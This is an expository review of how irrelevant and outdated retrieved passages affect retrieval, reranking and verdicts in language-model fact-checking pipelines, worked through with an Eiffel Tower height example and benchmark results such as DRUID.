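# Irrelevant passages in retrieved evidence and their effect on fact-checking by language models

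## How a fact-checking pipeline gathers evidence, and where irrelevant passages enter

Automated fact-checking uses software to judge whether statements are true. It was developed to help human fact-checkers, who cannot keep pace with what people post online, and is now also used to check text that language models produce. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 papers and describes a process in which software picks out the statements that need checking, searches for evidence, compares each statement with what the search found, and writes an explanation.

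Fact-checking systems search for evidence because a language model's parametric knowledge, meaning what it can answer from training alone, has gaps and goes out of date. They usually fetch passages (chunks of text, from a few sentences to a page) and place them in the model's prompt. A search rarely returns only useful passages. Noise is any passage that reaches the model but does not help decide the claim.

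### From a text to a list of candidates

A fact-checking pipeline checks claims, which are single statements that someone can check. *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023) divides the work into eight steps. A checker splits the text into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, drops those not worth checking, collects evidence, determines what each piece of evidence implies for the claim, decides whether the claim needs correcting, edits it, and reassembles the text. For example, the checker replaces "It" with "Canada" in "It does not have a king" so that a search can find evidence about the right country. *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) reports better evidence for 17 of the 21 sentences that its method rewrote.

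Splitting a claim also gives the search narrower targets. In Zheng, Li and colleagues' *Fact in Fragments* (2025), a language model extracts one small fact from a complex claim, checks it, and uses the result to choose the next fact. The simplest search query is the claim itself, but Wang and colleagues had ChatGPT write several queries for each claim and sent them to Google.

For example, the claim "An antenna added in March 2022 raised the Eiffel Tower to 330 metres" is true. WorldDAB's *TDF Group installs new DAB+ antenna on Eiffel Tower* (2022) reports that the broadcasting company TDF flew a six-metre radio antenna to the top by helicopter on 15 March 2022, and the Associated Press's *Eiffel Tower Grows Even Higher* (2022) reports that the tower grew from 324 to 330 metres. The older figure of 324 metres was correct for two decades, and SkyscraperPage traces it to an antenna added in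 2000. It still appears online, for example in WorldAtlas' *How Tall Is the Eiffel Tower?*.

The four candidate passages below are constructed for illustration. The facts in them are real, and each passage is 27 words long.

| Passage | Text | BM25 score |
|---|---|---|
| Older page | The Eiffel Tower is 324 metres tall with its antenna. A new antenna added in 2000 raised the tower by about five metres from its previous height. | 32.6 |
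| News report, 2022 | The Eiffel Tower grew by six metres on Tuesday when a helicopter lowered a new radio antenna onto its summit. The monument now stands 330 metres high. | 27.9 |
| Tokyo Tower | Tokyo Tower, a broadcasting mast finished in 1958, took its inspiration from the Eiffel Tower. With its antenna the Japanese tower reaches 333 metres above the ground. | 22.8 |
| Thermal expansion | Iron expands in the heat, so the Eiffel Tower stands several inches taller in summer than in winter. Bridges need gaps between their parts for this reason. | 11.1 |

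The scores come from BM25, a formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. It is one of the two common methods of first-stage retrieval, the fast search that picks candidates out of a large collection:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{idf}(t)\cdot\frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1+1)}{f(t,d)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{\text{avg}}\right)}$$

Here f(t,d) is the number of times word t occurs in passage d, |d| is the passage's length and avg is the average passage length in the collection. The weight idf(t) is higher for rarer words. The constants k₁ and b are usually about 1.2 and 0.75. In a passage of average length, a word adds its weight if it occurs once and 1.375 times its weight if it occurs twice. The table assumes average length, exact word matches and a collection of a million passages, with plausible weights: Eiffel 6.9, 330 6.2, antenna 5.8, tower 4.2, raised 3.9, metres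 3.5, added 3.2.

The older page ranks higher because its wording is closer to the claim's. It contains "added" and "raised", and it repeats "antenna". Only the news report contains the decisive number, "330", but matching one rare word does not raise its score enough to outrank the older page. Under these assumptions, the news report would rank higher only if "330" occurred in fewer than about twenty of the million passages.

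Dense retrieval, the other common method, uses a trained encoder to turn the claim and every passage into vectors, then ranks the passages by the angle between their vectors and the claim's. It can match "grew by six metres" with "raised", although they share no words. But passages about the same tower, its antenna and its height get similar vectors even if they contain different years and numbers. Many systems therefore run both searches. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) merge the two ranked lists by giving each passage a score of 1/(60 + its rank) for each list that contains it, then ranking at most 40 candidates by their total scores.

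### Reranking, verdict and correction

A reranker is a slower model that reads the claim together with each candidate, scores the pair and reorders the list. The system keeps only the k highest-ranked passages, called the top-k. Pavlíček and colleagues keep at most eight, and Wang and colleagues keep five. Zheng and colleagues train their reranker against noise, using examples where a language model has rated how much each candidate helps to verify the fact.

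A good reranker may well move the 2022 news report to the top, since only that report contains the figure 330. It may also leave the older page there, because that page describes an antenna that raised the tower in nearly the same words as the claim, and nothing in the news passage confirms the date March 2022. A passage can get a high relevance score for matching the claim's subject even if it doesn't settle whether the claim is true.

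Suppose the order stays as it was. Annotators preparing a test would mark the news report as gold evidence, the passage that decides the claim. Four measures then describe the ranking:

- Precision is the share of returned passages that are relevant, here one in four.
- Recall is the share of all relevant passages that the search returned, here one out of one.
- Precision at rank 1 is the share of claims whose top passage is relevant, and this claim counts as a miss.
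- Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) adds up the relevance of the passages, discounts each by the logarithm of its position, and divides by the total for an ideal order; here it is 1/log₂3, or 0.63 out of 1.

So the search has perfect recall and the wrong passage on top.

The verifier, the model that reads the claim and the top-k passages, then returns a verdict: supported, refuted or not enough information. *ClaimCheck* (2025) is tested on AVeriTeC, a dataset of 4,568 real claims from 50 fact-checking organisations, which adds a fourth verdict for conflicting evidence. Researchers often score verdicts by macro-F1, which computes F1, a combination of precision and recall, for each verdict class and averages the results, so that rare verdicts count as much as common ones.

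If k is 1, the verifier receives only the older page, which gives 324 where the claim gives 330, so it marks the claim as refuted. If k is 2, it receives both figures but no date to show which is current, and it can choose one or abstain from a verdict. A recent model may get this claim right from parametric knowledge, because the antenna was added before its training data ends. It would have no such help with a later event.

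The corrector rewrites a statement judged false so that it agrees with the retrieved evidence. Wang and colleagues tell their annotators to make the smallest edit that removes the error. With the older page as evidence, following that rule changes one number, giving "An antenna added in March 2022 raised the Eiffel Tower to 324 metres". The corrector has made a true sentence false, and it can cite a real web page for the false version.

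### Kinds of noise

A random passage, such as a recipe for onion soup, has no connection to the claim. The Tokyo Tower and thermal-expansion passages are distractors, which are irrelevant passages on a related topic that can mislead a model because they resemble evidence. A distractor is "hard" if it is very likely to mislead the model. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025), a study of question answering, describes several forms of distractor. Some only share the topic, while others contain a wrong answer inside a hypothetical, a denial ("it is a common misconception that...") or a hedge ("may have been").

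*NOVA* (2026) sorts on-topic noise by what it shares with the query. The thermal passage shares the entity, the Eiffel Tower. The Tokyo passage comes closer to sharing the relation, since it gives a tower's height with its antenna, but for the wrong tower. The Tokyo passage is probably more dangerous because it supplies the right kind of number, and a careless reader could compare its 333 with the Eiffel Tower's 330.

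An outdated passage was correct when it was written. The older page is an example, and it also conflicts with the gold evidence, since the two cannot both describe the tower today. Error, satire and selective framing are other causes of conflict. A verifier can in principle dismiss an outdated passage by its date, but the date doesn't help it spot an error on a recent page. Attackers can also plant misleading passages, which is a security problem with its own literature, separate from accidental noise.

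Studies define their labels differently, so their numbers are hard to compare. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 16,331 Reddit documents for 2,648 political claims and labelled 72.5% of them "unrelated". That label includes posts that are on topic but do not help, so most of these documents are distractors in the sense used above. The labels were based on how each document affected GPT-4's verdict. GPT-4 judged each claim with a single document, and the document counted as misleading if the verdict was wrong. This method scales well, but the labels depend on GPT-4's weaknesses as much as on the text.

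### Three places where noise enters

*LLM-Oriented Information Retrieval* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for removing noise and traces that noise to the collection, the retriever and the assembly of the prompt.

The pipeline starts with a collection of documents, which may contain duplicates, spam, machine-written text and outdated facts. The older page was already in the collection before any search ran. A collection can also lack the evidence altogether. Pavlíček and colleagues checked 99 AVeriTeC claims against archives of web pages gathered for those claims, and only 39 had every page that the annotators had cited. When evidence is missing, the search still fills the top-k with whatever ranks next.

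Irrelevant passages enter at the retriever, which selects passages close to the claim in wording or meaning whether or not they bear on it. In a study by Wang and colleagues, annotators read the top five passages for each of 661 claims, after a Google search and reranking, and judged 2,057 of the 3,305 passages (62%) irrelevant. The share may be lower on ordinary text, because the chatbot answers in the dataset were chosen for being likely to contain errors. The evidence was worst for the 222 claims that annotators could not decide from the automatically retrieved passages, where a verifier most needs to abstain. Only 17 of the roughly 1,110 passages for those claims clearly supported or refuted anything.

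Pavlíček and colleagues show how such passages can affect a verifier. They used the same 9-billion-parameter model to check 65 claims twice, choosing claims that Wikipedia has too little information to decide. The first run searched a few dozen annotated passages, which included nothing on the subject of 39 of the claims, and the system correctly abstained on 49 of the 65. The second run searched all of Wikipedia, 20.8 million passages, with plenty of pages on the right subjects. Correct abstentions fell to 14, and in 48 of the 51 errors the system judged the claim supported or refuted. The absolute figures may not carry over to new claims, because the researchers had used these ones while developing the system. The drop is still hard to explain away, because the claims, the model and the limit on passages stayed the same.

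Amiraz and colleagues found that a reranker made the irrelevant passages in the top five positions more distracting on average, since those that get past a stricter filter tend to be more convincing.

Irrelevant passages can enter last when software assembles the prompt by cutting pages into chunks, merging them and putting them in order. Cutting can remove the one detail that makes a passage usable. The Reuters story in Euronews' *Eiffel Tower grows six metres after new antenna attached* (2022) places the event on "Tuesday", with no month in the body text. A model that receives only two sentences of the story can't look for a date elsewhere on the web page, as a reader could. Since most systems cut pages before they search, the loss harms the ranking too. Adding "March 2022" to the start of the constructed news passage, with a plausible weight of 3 to 3.5 for each word, raises its BM25 score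 to about 33.4, just ahead of the older page.

The number of passages also matters at this stage. Dai and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, on 500 questions from a standard question-answering set. With a single gold passage, it answered 43.2% correctly. Adding nine noise passages reduced accuracy to between 22.2% and 26.6%, depending on the gold passage's position, which was about the same as the 23.6% it scored with no passages. With only noise passages, accuracy fell to 8.0%, so the noise made the model fail on questions it could otherwise answer. A newer model would presumably lose less accuracy, and the test measured short answers rather than fact-checking verdicts.

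### What mixing sources adds

Vykopal and colleagues list the usual sources as Wikipedia, news archives, scientific literature and the open web, with evidence in the form of prose, tables or scientific data. The main test sets mostly keep these separate. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), FEVER draws on Wikipedia, FEVEROUS adds tables, SciFact uses scientific abstracts and AVeriTeC uses web evidence, and all four supply clean, complete evidence. A deployed system that searches several sources at once can retrieve a mix of sources and formats, with no guarantee that the evidence is clean or complete.

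The most obvious difficulty is format. A table row such as "Eiffel Tower, Paris, 1889, 330" is not a sentence, and the heading that identifies 330 as the height in metres may be in another chunk. An encoder trained on prose may rank the row below a conversational paragraph that does not give the height. Dates cause a less obvious problem. Editors update encyclopedia articles, but a news archive keeps each report unchanged, so a search of the archive can return one article that gives the height as 324 metres and another that gives it as 330, both accurate when published.

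Scores from different sources are also not comparable, because BM25 calculates a word's weight within one collection. "Tower" is rare in medical abstracts, so it adds more to the score of an abstract about a fall from a tower crane than to the score of the 2022 report in a news archive. Merging by rank avoids comparing the scores but introduces a different error. If ranks start from zero, as in Pavlíček and colleagues' version, the top passage of every list scores 1/60, however poor the list. The best medical abstract for the Eiffel Tower claim would then tie with the best news report, and the reranker would have to remove the abstract.

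A reputable source does not guarantee a usable passage either. The Council on Vertical Urbanism's *Eiffel Tower* page, part of the database behind rankings of the world's tallest buildings, lists an architectural height of 300 metres, which excludes antennas, and a height to the tip of 330 metres. If the pipeline splits the page into chunks between these two figures, the verifier may receive only the first and refute the true claim that the tower is 330 metres tall.

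## Theory: why ranking by relevance lets useless passages through

Better rerankers reduce the number of useless passages that reach the verifier, but any system that ranks by relevance will let some through, partly because of arithmetic and partly because of what rerankers learn to measure. Some versions of this argument fit the data from real systems better than others.

### Useless candidates outnumber useful ones

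Suppose that the first-stage search returns 200 candidates for a claim and that 3 of them help to decide it. Even a reranker that accepts 90% of useful passages and only 2% of useless ones lets through, on average, 2.7 useful passages (90% of 3) and 3.9 useless ones (2% of 197), so only 41% of the passages that reach the verifier are useful. If the search returns 1,000 candidates with the same 3 useful ones, about 20 useless passages get through and the useful share falls to 12%.

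In general, if a share π of the candidates is useful, and the reranker accepts a share t of the useful ones and a share f of the useless ones, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}$$

Doctors face the same problem when they screen for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even if the test is accurate. When π is small, precision depends mostly on f. In the example with 200 candidates, raising t from 90% to 100% improves precision only from 41% to 43%, while halving f improves it to 58%. To reach 90% precision, the reranker could accept only about one in 650 useless passages.

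This calculation is weak because it holds f constant. A search returns its best matches first, so candidates 201 to 1,000 resemble the claim less than the first 200 do, and they should be easier for a reranker to reject. If it accepted only 0.2% of them, precision would fall from 41% to 33%, a much smaller drop than with a constant f.

In *Probabilistic Relevance Decisions for Semantic Retrieval*, Tatar and Şener (2026) ran a dense search over 5,183 documents for 300 scientific claims. They reranked the results with two commercial models that return a probability instead of text, Jev from TypeSafe and an OpenAI equivalent. Across all claims, the first 50 candidates per claim included 298 known relevant documents, or about one in 50. The next 50 included 8, or about one in 1,900. Doubling the list therefore added almost only irrelevant documents, but the rankings barely changed. Jev's nDCG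 over the top ten went from 0.780 to 0.785, and the OpenAI model's from 0.754 to 0.753. Results elsewhere vary. *Drowning in Documents* (Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues, 2024) measured a decline once rerankers scored enough candidates, whereas *Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (2026) reports a gain of about 20% from reranking 100 candidates instead of 10 with a strong reasoning model.

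Measured values of f can also be too high, because test sets usually count an unlabelled passage as useless. *Rank1* (2025) introduced a reranker of the same name that writes out its reasoning before it scores a passage. Its developers judged the unlabelled passages that one version had placed in the top ten and found 87% of them relevant.

The share of useful candidates can also shrink as a system keeps searching. *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026) studies systems that search in rounds and finds that the early rounds use up the easy information. With one reranker, the average score of individual documents fell from 22.4 in the first round to 16.6 in the last. A fact-checker that splits a claim into smaller facts and searches for each may see the same decline on the facts it searches for last.

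### The highest of many useless scores

Now suppose that the scores of useless passages follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single useless passage then scores above 3 about once in 740 times. But the top of the list depends on the highest score among all the useless passages, which grows with their number n. The table compares this highest score with that of a useful passage that scores 3.

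| Useless passages (n) | Expected highest score | Chance that at least one scores above 3 | Average number above 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 13% | 0.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 74% | 1.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | nearly 100% | 13 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | nearly 100% | 1,350 |

The highest score among n useless passages grows slowly, roughly as √(2 ln n), but without limit. Among 1,000 useless passages, the useful one usually does not rank first but stays in the top five 99% of the time. Among 10,000, it almost never ranks in the top five.

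Reimers and Gurevych (2020), in *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes*, proved a version of this for dense retrieval. If each useless passage has a chance p of lying closer to the query than the useful one does, and the vectors are independent, the chance that at least one of n − 1 useless passages does so is

$$1-(1-p)^{\,n-1}$$

The probability p that an irrelevant passage outranks the useful one follows from geometry. Each passage is a point on a sphere, and the passages that outrank the useful one lie in a cap around the query, with the useful passage on its edge. When the vectors have fewer dimensions, the cap covers a larger share of the sphere, so more irrelevant passages outrank the useful one.

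Real scores are neither normal nor independent, but a weaker form of the argument still holds. If each of n useless passages outscores the useful one with probability p, then on average np of them will, regardless of the scores' distribution or correlation. Correlation does change how the errors are spread across claims. If useless passages tend to score high together, perhaps because they are copied from one another, many claims will have no useless passages ranked above the evidence and a few will have dozens.

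The score a useful passage needs to avoid being displaced depends on the shape of the distribution of useless passages' scores. An exponential distribution with the same standard deviation has a longer tail, and its expected highest score rises from 4.2 above the average at n = 100 to 8.8 at n = 10,000. If the scores of useless passages have a ceiling and the useful passage scores above it, p is zero and no number of useless passages can displace the useful one.

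Reimers and Gurevych tested their result with random strings of letters, which were certain to be useless as passages. They trained an encoder on web-search questions and counted the questions for which at least one string outranked the relevant passage. In their best setting, this happened for 2.1% of questions with 100,000 strings in the index and for 7.0% with 100 million. BM25 never ranked a string above the relevant passage, because random strings hardly ever contain a word from the question.

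These error rates are far higher than the formula gives for vectors spread evenly over the sphere, because real encoders crowd their vectors into a small part of it. But errors grew much more slowly than a fixed p would imply, increasing only 3.3 times when there were a thousand times as many strings. This is probably because the strings' vectors cluster together, so if the first 100,000 are far from a question, the rest probably are too.

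A large collection also makes reranking harder, because the search selects the useless passages that most resemble the claim. In Tatar and Şener's experiment, Jev gave documents without a relevance label an average score of 0.02 out of 1 when the researchers had drawn them at random, and 0.10 when dense search had picked them. Some of the picked documents may be relevant despite having no label, but the 2% in the first calculation depends on the search as well as on the reranker.

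### Ordering is not filtering

Both arguments are about useless passages competing with useful ones. Sometimes there are no useful ones, and a fixed top-k then holds only noise. To avoid this, a system could drop every passage below some score. That works only if a score means the same thing for every claim, and the usual training does not ensure this. A common training loss for rerankers is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s_+}}{\sum_i e^{s_i}}$$

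where s₊ is the score of the relevant passage and the sum runs over all the passages for that query. Adding the same number to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss does not change. Dinzinger, Ghosh Dastidar and Granitzer (2026), in *System One Models Are Not Better Rerankers*, note that common ranking losses share this property. A model can score one claim's passages 7, 2 and 1 and another's 1, −4 and −5 at no cost in training, and a cut-off of 3 would then remove the second claim's best evidence.

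Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, looked for cut-offs that carry over between test sets from the TREC Deep Learning track, a series of search evaluations. For RankLLaMA-13B, a reranker whose scores have no upper or lower limit, the best cut-off on one measure was about 5 on the 2022 set and about 0 on the 2023 set. Moving the cut-off made much less difference for Rank1, whose scores are mostly close to 0 or 1.

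A score is calibrated if it matches the observed frequency, so that 90% of the passages scored 0.9 are relevant. Zhuang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ranking*, compared seven models with human judgements on TREC data and found none of them calibrated. Of the passages that Jev scored above 0.9, 66% were relevant. The researchers then fitted a correction with two parameters on 2,257 labelled pairs, which cut Jev's average calibration error from 0.21 to 0.10 on a later test set drawn from a different collection. With the corrected probabilities p₁ to pₙ of a query's n candidates, listed from the highest down, they could choose a separate k for each query. For each possible k they estimated

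$$\text{expected F1}=\frac{2\,(p_1+\dots+p_k)}{k+(p_1+\dots+p_n)}$$

and chose the k with the highest value.

For example, five candidates might have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which add up to 2.2. The estimated F1 is 0.56 for keeping one passage, 0.81 for two and 0.77 for three, so the rule keeps two. On the test set, the rule reached an F1 of 0.64 with Jev, against 0.51 for always keeping ten passages. The best possible cut-offs would have reached 0.78.

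The rule never returns an empty list, which is a problem for fact-checking. Keeping no passages always gives 0, and keeping one gives a little more, even if the best candidate has a probability of 0.01. A fixed threshold can return an empty list, but it depends more heavily on the calibration, which holds only for data like those used to fit it.

Dinzinger and colleagues fitted the same kind of correction on questions with about one relevant passage each, then applied it to TREC queries, which have many more. The corrected probabilities were far too low. With a cut-off of 0.5, the F1 of the reranker Prism-4B fell from 0.51 to 0.06. In fact-checking, a correction fitted on claims with plenty of evidence would probably give probabilities that are too high for claims with none, and so let irrelevant passages through.

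Other methods need no labels because they use the shape of each list of scores. *Surprise* (2020) and *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* (2026) both use extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values. *Tail-Aware Adaptive-k* fits a standard distribution to the low-scoring end of the list. The fit is poor while that end still contains useful passages and stabilizes once it contains only noise, which shows where to cut the list. The theory applies to very long lists, but a reranked list may have only 100 entries. The method also selects passages whose scores stand out, so it can keep hard distractors, whose scores stand out too.

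### Relevance to a topic is not usefulness for a verdict

Even a perfectly calibrated score measures only relevance as the training labels define it. For a fact-checker, a passage d is useful if it would be more likely to exist were the claim c true than were it false, or the reverse:

$$\frac{P(d\mid c\text{ true})}{P(d\mid c\text{ false})}$$

A passage with a ratio well above 1 supports the claim, one with a ratio well below 1 counts against it, and one with a ratio near 1 is useless. The passage about iron expanding in the heat is about the Eiffel Tower's height, but it would read the same whether the tower measured 324 or 330 metres, so its ratio is 1. Methods that select passages by information gain try to estimate directly how much a passage should change belief in the claim.

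One simple remedy is to ask the reranker a better question. Tatar and Şener asked their models whether a document contained information that supported, contradicted or otherwise bore on the claim, but did not compare this with a plainer question. Dinzinger and colleagues compared asking whether a passage was relevant to the query with asking whether it answered the query. The second question cut Jev's calibration error from 0.22 to 0.08 but hardly changed the quality of its ranking. Neither question was about a verdict, so a larger change of wording might do more.

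False claims are hard to check because a search looks for text that resembles the claim. Someone has often written down a true claim in similar words, but the pages that most resemble a false claim are those that repeat the error. A passage that refutes the claim usually states a different fact, and the verifier has to notice the contradiction. Some false claims have no such passage. For the invented claim "Gustave Eiffel visited Tokyo in 1910", presumably no page says that he didn't, and refuting it would take a full record of his travels. The search will still return pages about Eiffel, Tokyo and the Tokyo Tower.

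When nobody has written about a claim, none of the candidates are useful, so π and precision are both zero however good the reranker is. If there are 200 useless candidates and f is 2%, four get through on average, and the reranker rejects all 200 for only about one such claim in 57.

These are the claims for which "not enough information" is the right verdict. One good passage among five can be enough to support a claim, but the verifier abstains correctly only if none of the five misleads it. If each useless passage had a 5% chance of causing it to support or refute the claim, independently of the others, it would go wrong on 23% of these claims with five passages and on 40% with ten. Real passages are not independent, but the predicted direction is consistent with the drop in correct abstentions that Pavlíček and colleagues saw when they widened the search to all of Wikipedia. Macro-F1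 weights each verdict equally, so it reflects these errors even in test sets where such claims are rare.

### Is distraction built into attention?

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that language models cannot help being distracted by the useless passages that reach them. A language model processes text through attention: it updates its representation of each token (a word or part of one) with a weighted average of information from other tokens. The weights come from the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each token's score and divides by the total. Since e to any power is positive, no token in view gets a weight of exactly zero. If a token from a relevant passage scores s₁ and a token from an irrelevant one scores s₂, the irrelevant token's weight divided by the relevant token's is

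$$e^{\,s_2-s_1}$$

An attention score measures how well two vectors match, one for the token being updated and one for a token it may draw on. The score is the vectors' dot product divided by the square root of their dimension. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so a slightly better match gets a much larger weight. Mohsin and colleagues conclude that a chance resemblance can draw attention to a distractor and that distraction is "inherent to the softmax attention mechanism".

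The formula is right, but it can also make an irrelevant token's weight very small. If the irrelevant token scores 10 lower than a relevant one, its weight is 22,000 times smaller. When one relevant token competes with 1,000 irrelevant ones that all score the same, it gets 13% of the total weight if it scores 5 higher than they do, and 96% if it scores 10 higher. Softmax allows either gap, and training determines how large the gap is. Mohsin and colleagues themselves propose training models with a penalty for attention to irrelevant passages, and they accept that this kind of training reduces distraction, though it takes a lot of computation.

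The step from attention to wrong answers is weaker. Mohsin and colleagues write the probability of an answer y as an average over the passages:

$$P(y\mid q,D_r)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,P(y\mid q,d_i)$$

Here q is the question, D_r is the set of retrieved passages and αᵢ is the share of attention that passage dᵢ receives. They assume this equation rather than derive it. A real model combines the passages over many layers instead of answering once per passage and averaging the results. It also draws on the question and on parametric knowledge, for which the equation has no term. A token with a large attention weight may also contribute information that hardly affects the answer.

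Even if the equation held, a distractor could receive some weight without changing the verdict. Suppose the gold evidence gets 60% of the attention and would alone give "supported" a probability of 0.9, while four distractors share the other 40% and would each give "supported" 0.1 and "refuted" 0.9. The average for "supported" is 0.58, so the verdict stays correct with less confidence. Under the equation, the verdict becomes wrong only if the distractors gain enough weight or are misleading enough, and knowing that softmax weights are never zero does not tell us how often that happens.

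Only experiments can show how much irrelevant passages reduce accuracy. Mohsin and colleagues cite a drop of up to 30% from a single irrelevant passage, but that is a maximum, not a typical effect. When Dai and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat three gold passages, its accuracy fell from 51.4% with two noise passages to 41.8% with seven. Larger and newer models may have learnt to leave a wider gap between relevant and irrelevant tokens.

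Mohsin and colleagues also write that, once later layers work on contaminated representations, "post-hoc filtering cannot easily reverse the effect". This may be true inside a single run of the model, but they offer no experiment, and later layers can still attend to the gold evidence. It does not apply to a filter that removes passages before the model reads them, or to a system that spots a bad passage after the verdict, deletes it and runs the verifier again from the start. In both cases, the passage is absent from the run that produces the final verdict.

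The warning applies more to an agent that searches many times in one session. By the time the agent discards a passage, it may have written notes or chosen new searches because of the passage, and these stay in the context unless the system removes them too.

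## Benchmark tests of rerankers

Any reranker can be expected to let some useless passages through, and most measurements of how well real rerankers perform come from ranking benchmarks. A ranking benchmark consists of queries, a collection of documents, and human judgements of which documents are relevant to each query. A search fetches candidates for each query, often 100 of them. Each reranker reorders the same candidates, and a script scores the new order against the judgements, usually by nDCG over the top ten. The baseline is the score of the search's original order, so a reranker that scores below it has made the ranking worse.

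The initial search also limits what any reranker can achieve. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (Gruber, 2026) used two sets of queries about mathematical theorems. BM25's top 100 results contained a relevant document for only 18 to 20% of these queries, so no reranker could succeed on the rest.

Most reranker benchmarks use questions or web searches as queries. Only three of the test sets below use claims: DRUID, SciFact, and a set from the CheckThat! competition that pairs social media claims with scientific publications. Results on the others apply to fact-checking only by analogy.

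### What the scores leave out

Standard benchmarks score the reranked list without giving it to a verifier, so the scores cannot measure whether a useless passage would have changed a verdict. In the Eiffel Tower example, the outdated page ranked first and the 2022 news report second, which gave a precision at rank 1 of zero and an nDCG of 0.63. Both scores would stay the same if a recipe for onion soup replaced the outdated page. But the outdated page would give a verifier that read only the top passage a reason to refute the claim, and the recipe would not.

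Benchmarks usually exclude claims without any evidence as well, because nDCG is undefined when nothing in the collection is relevant. Ranking scores therefore mostly omit the claims on which a verifier should abstain, where the theory predicts the most trouble.

A reranker also loses points for finding good evidence that nobody has labelled, as the developers of Rank1 found. *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026) fills in missing labels using two language-model agents. One starts by arguing that a document is relevant and the other that it is not. They criticise each other's arguments over several rounds, and the method accepts a label if they agree and escalates the case if they don't.

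Labels can also mark irrelevant passages as relevant. Gruber's benchmark includes chunks of 2,000 tokens, and each chunk inherits the label of its source document. A chunk that gives only the Eiffel Tower's architectural height of 300 metres would count as relevant if the evidence needed to check the claim were elsewhere in the document.

### Fact-checked claims with web evidence

In *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025) ran the benchmark test closest to a fact-checker's situation, comparing six rerankers with BM25 on three datasets. Natural Questions pairs search-engine questions with Wikipedia passages, LitQA2 contains biomedical questions about research papers, and DRUID contains fact-checked claims with passages from the web. In DRUID, a passage is gold only if it is enough to support or refute the claim, which is close to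 what a fact-checker needs to reach a verdict.

One of its claims is that WikiLeaks had published the first list of "black money" holders in Swiss banks. Two passages from fact-checking websites refute it. A third passage announces that a second list of Indian account holders will be shared, and a fourth only refers to an attached file called "List of Black Money Holders from Wiki". The last two share many words with the claim but don't show whether it is true. A newly invented claim would not yet have fact-checks like the first two passages.

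The 875 DRUID claims have two to five passages each, about four on average, and about two of these are gold, so a random pick would be right about half the time. BM25 put a gold passage first for 66% of the claims, and the best rerankers did so for 73%. The gap was much wider on Natural Questions, where BM25 scored 46% and GPT-4o 85%.

DRUID's passages had already been chosen with a reranker from the company Cohere, which partly explains the small gain. That reranker had removed the passages that were easiest to reject, so a second one added less than it would to raw search results. The test therefore probably understates what reranking contributes to a whole pipeline. It better shows how rerankers handle the passages that survive a first filter.

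To find out where the rerankers failed, Hagström and colleagues defined a separation measure. For a query q with a set G of gold passages and a set U of useless ones, and any measure of similarity S,

$$D_S=\max_{g\in G}S(q,g)-\max_{u\in U}S(q,u)$$

The measure is the claim's similarity to the most similar gold passage minus its similarity to the most similar distractor. With BM25 as the similarity function S, the Eiffel Tower claim gets 27.9 − 32.6 = −4.7. A negative value means that some distractor matches the words of the claim better than any gold passage does. BM25 scores depend on the collection, so −4.7 is not comparable with the study's own values.

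Hagström and colleagues split the DRUID claims into two groups at −0.5, and one fifth fell below that value. The table gives precision at rank 1 for all claims with two versions of the query, and for each group with the plain version.

| Ranker | All claims, plain query | All claims, adapted query | D below −0.5 (20% of claims) | D of −0.5 or more (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.00 | 0.83 |
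| Cohere | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.83 |
| Jina base | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| Jina turbo | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.83 |
| BGE | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.85 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.83 |

BM25 scores zero in the low group by definition, since a useless passage has the highest BM25 score for every claim in it. Rerankers should help on these claims because they can take meaning into account, while BM25 only counts words, but the best of them found the evidence only a third of the time. Cohere and the two Jina models did worse than a random pick, which would be right at least one time in five because each claim has at most five passages, including at least one gold passage. For the other 80% of claims, no reranker beat BM25 by more than 0.02, so almost all of the rerankers' advantage on DRUID comes from the claims they got right in the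 low group.

The split does not prove that shared words cause the errors, because any ranker that resembles BM25 will do badly on the claims where BM25 fails, and those claims may be hard for other reasons too. When Hagström and colleagues read some of the low cases, they found many distractors but also gold passages that made little sense without the rest of their page. They note that these datasets were not designed to separate the two causes. The pattern also appears with questions, where BGE fell from 0.85 to 0.31 on Natural Questions and from 0.92 to 0.47 on LitQA2.

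Changing the query helped more than changing the model. In the plain version, the reranker received only the claim. The adapted version included the question "Is the following claim accurate?" and the name of the person or group that had made the claim. GPT-4o rose from 0.73 to 0.83, and GPT-4o mini from 0.72 to 0.79. The score of Cohere's model, which was built to score relevance, barely changed. These results provide some of the evidence missing from the experiments with Jev, where neither wording mentioned a verdict. But because the adapted version also added the claimant's name, the name may account for part of the gain. Even at 0.83, a useless passage comes first for about one claim in six.

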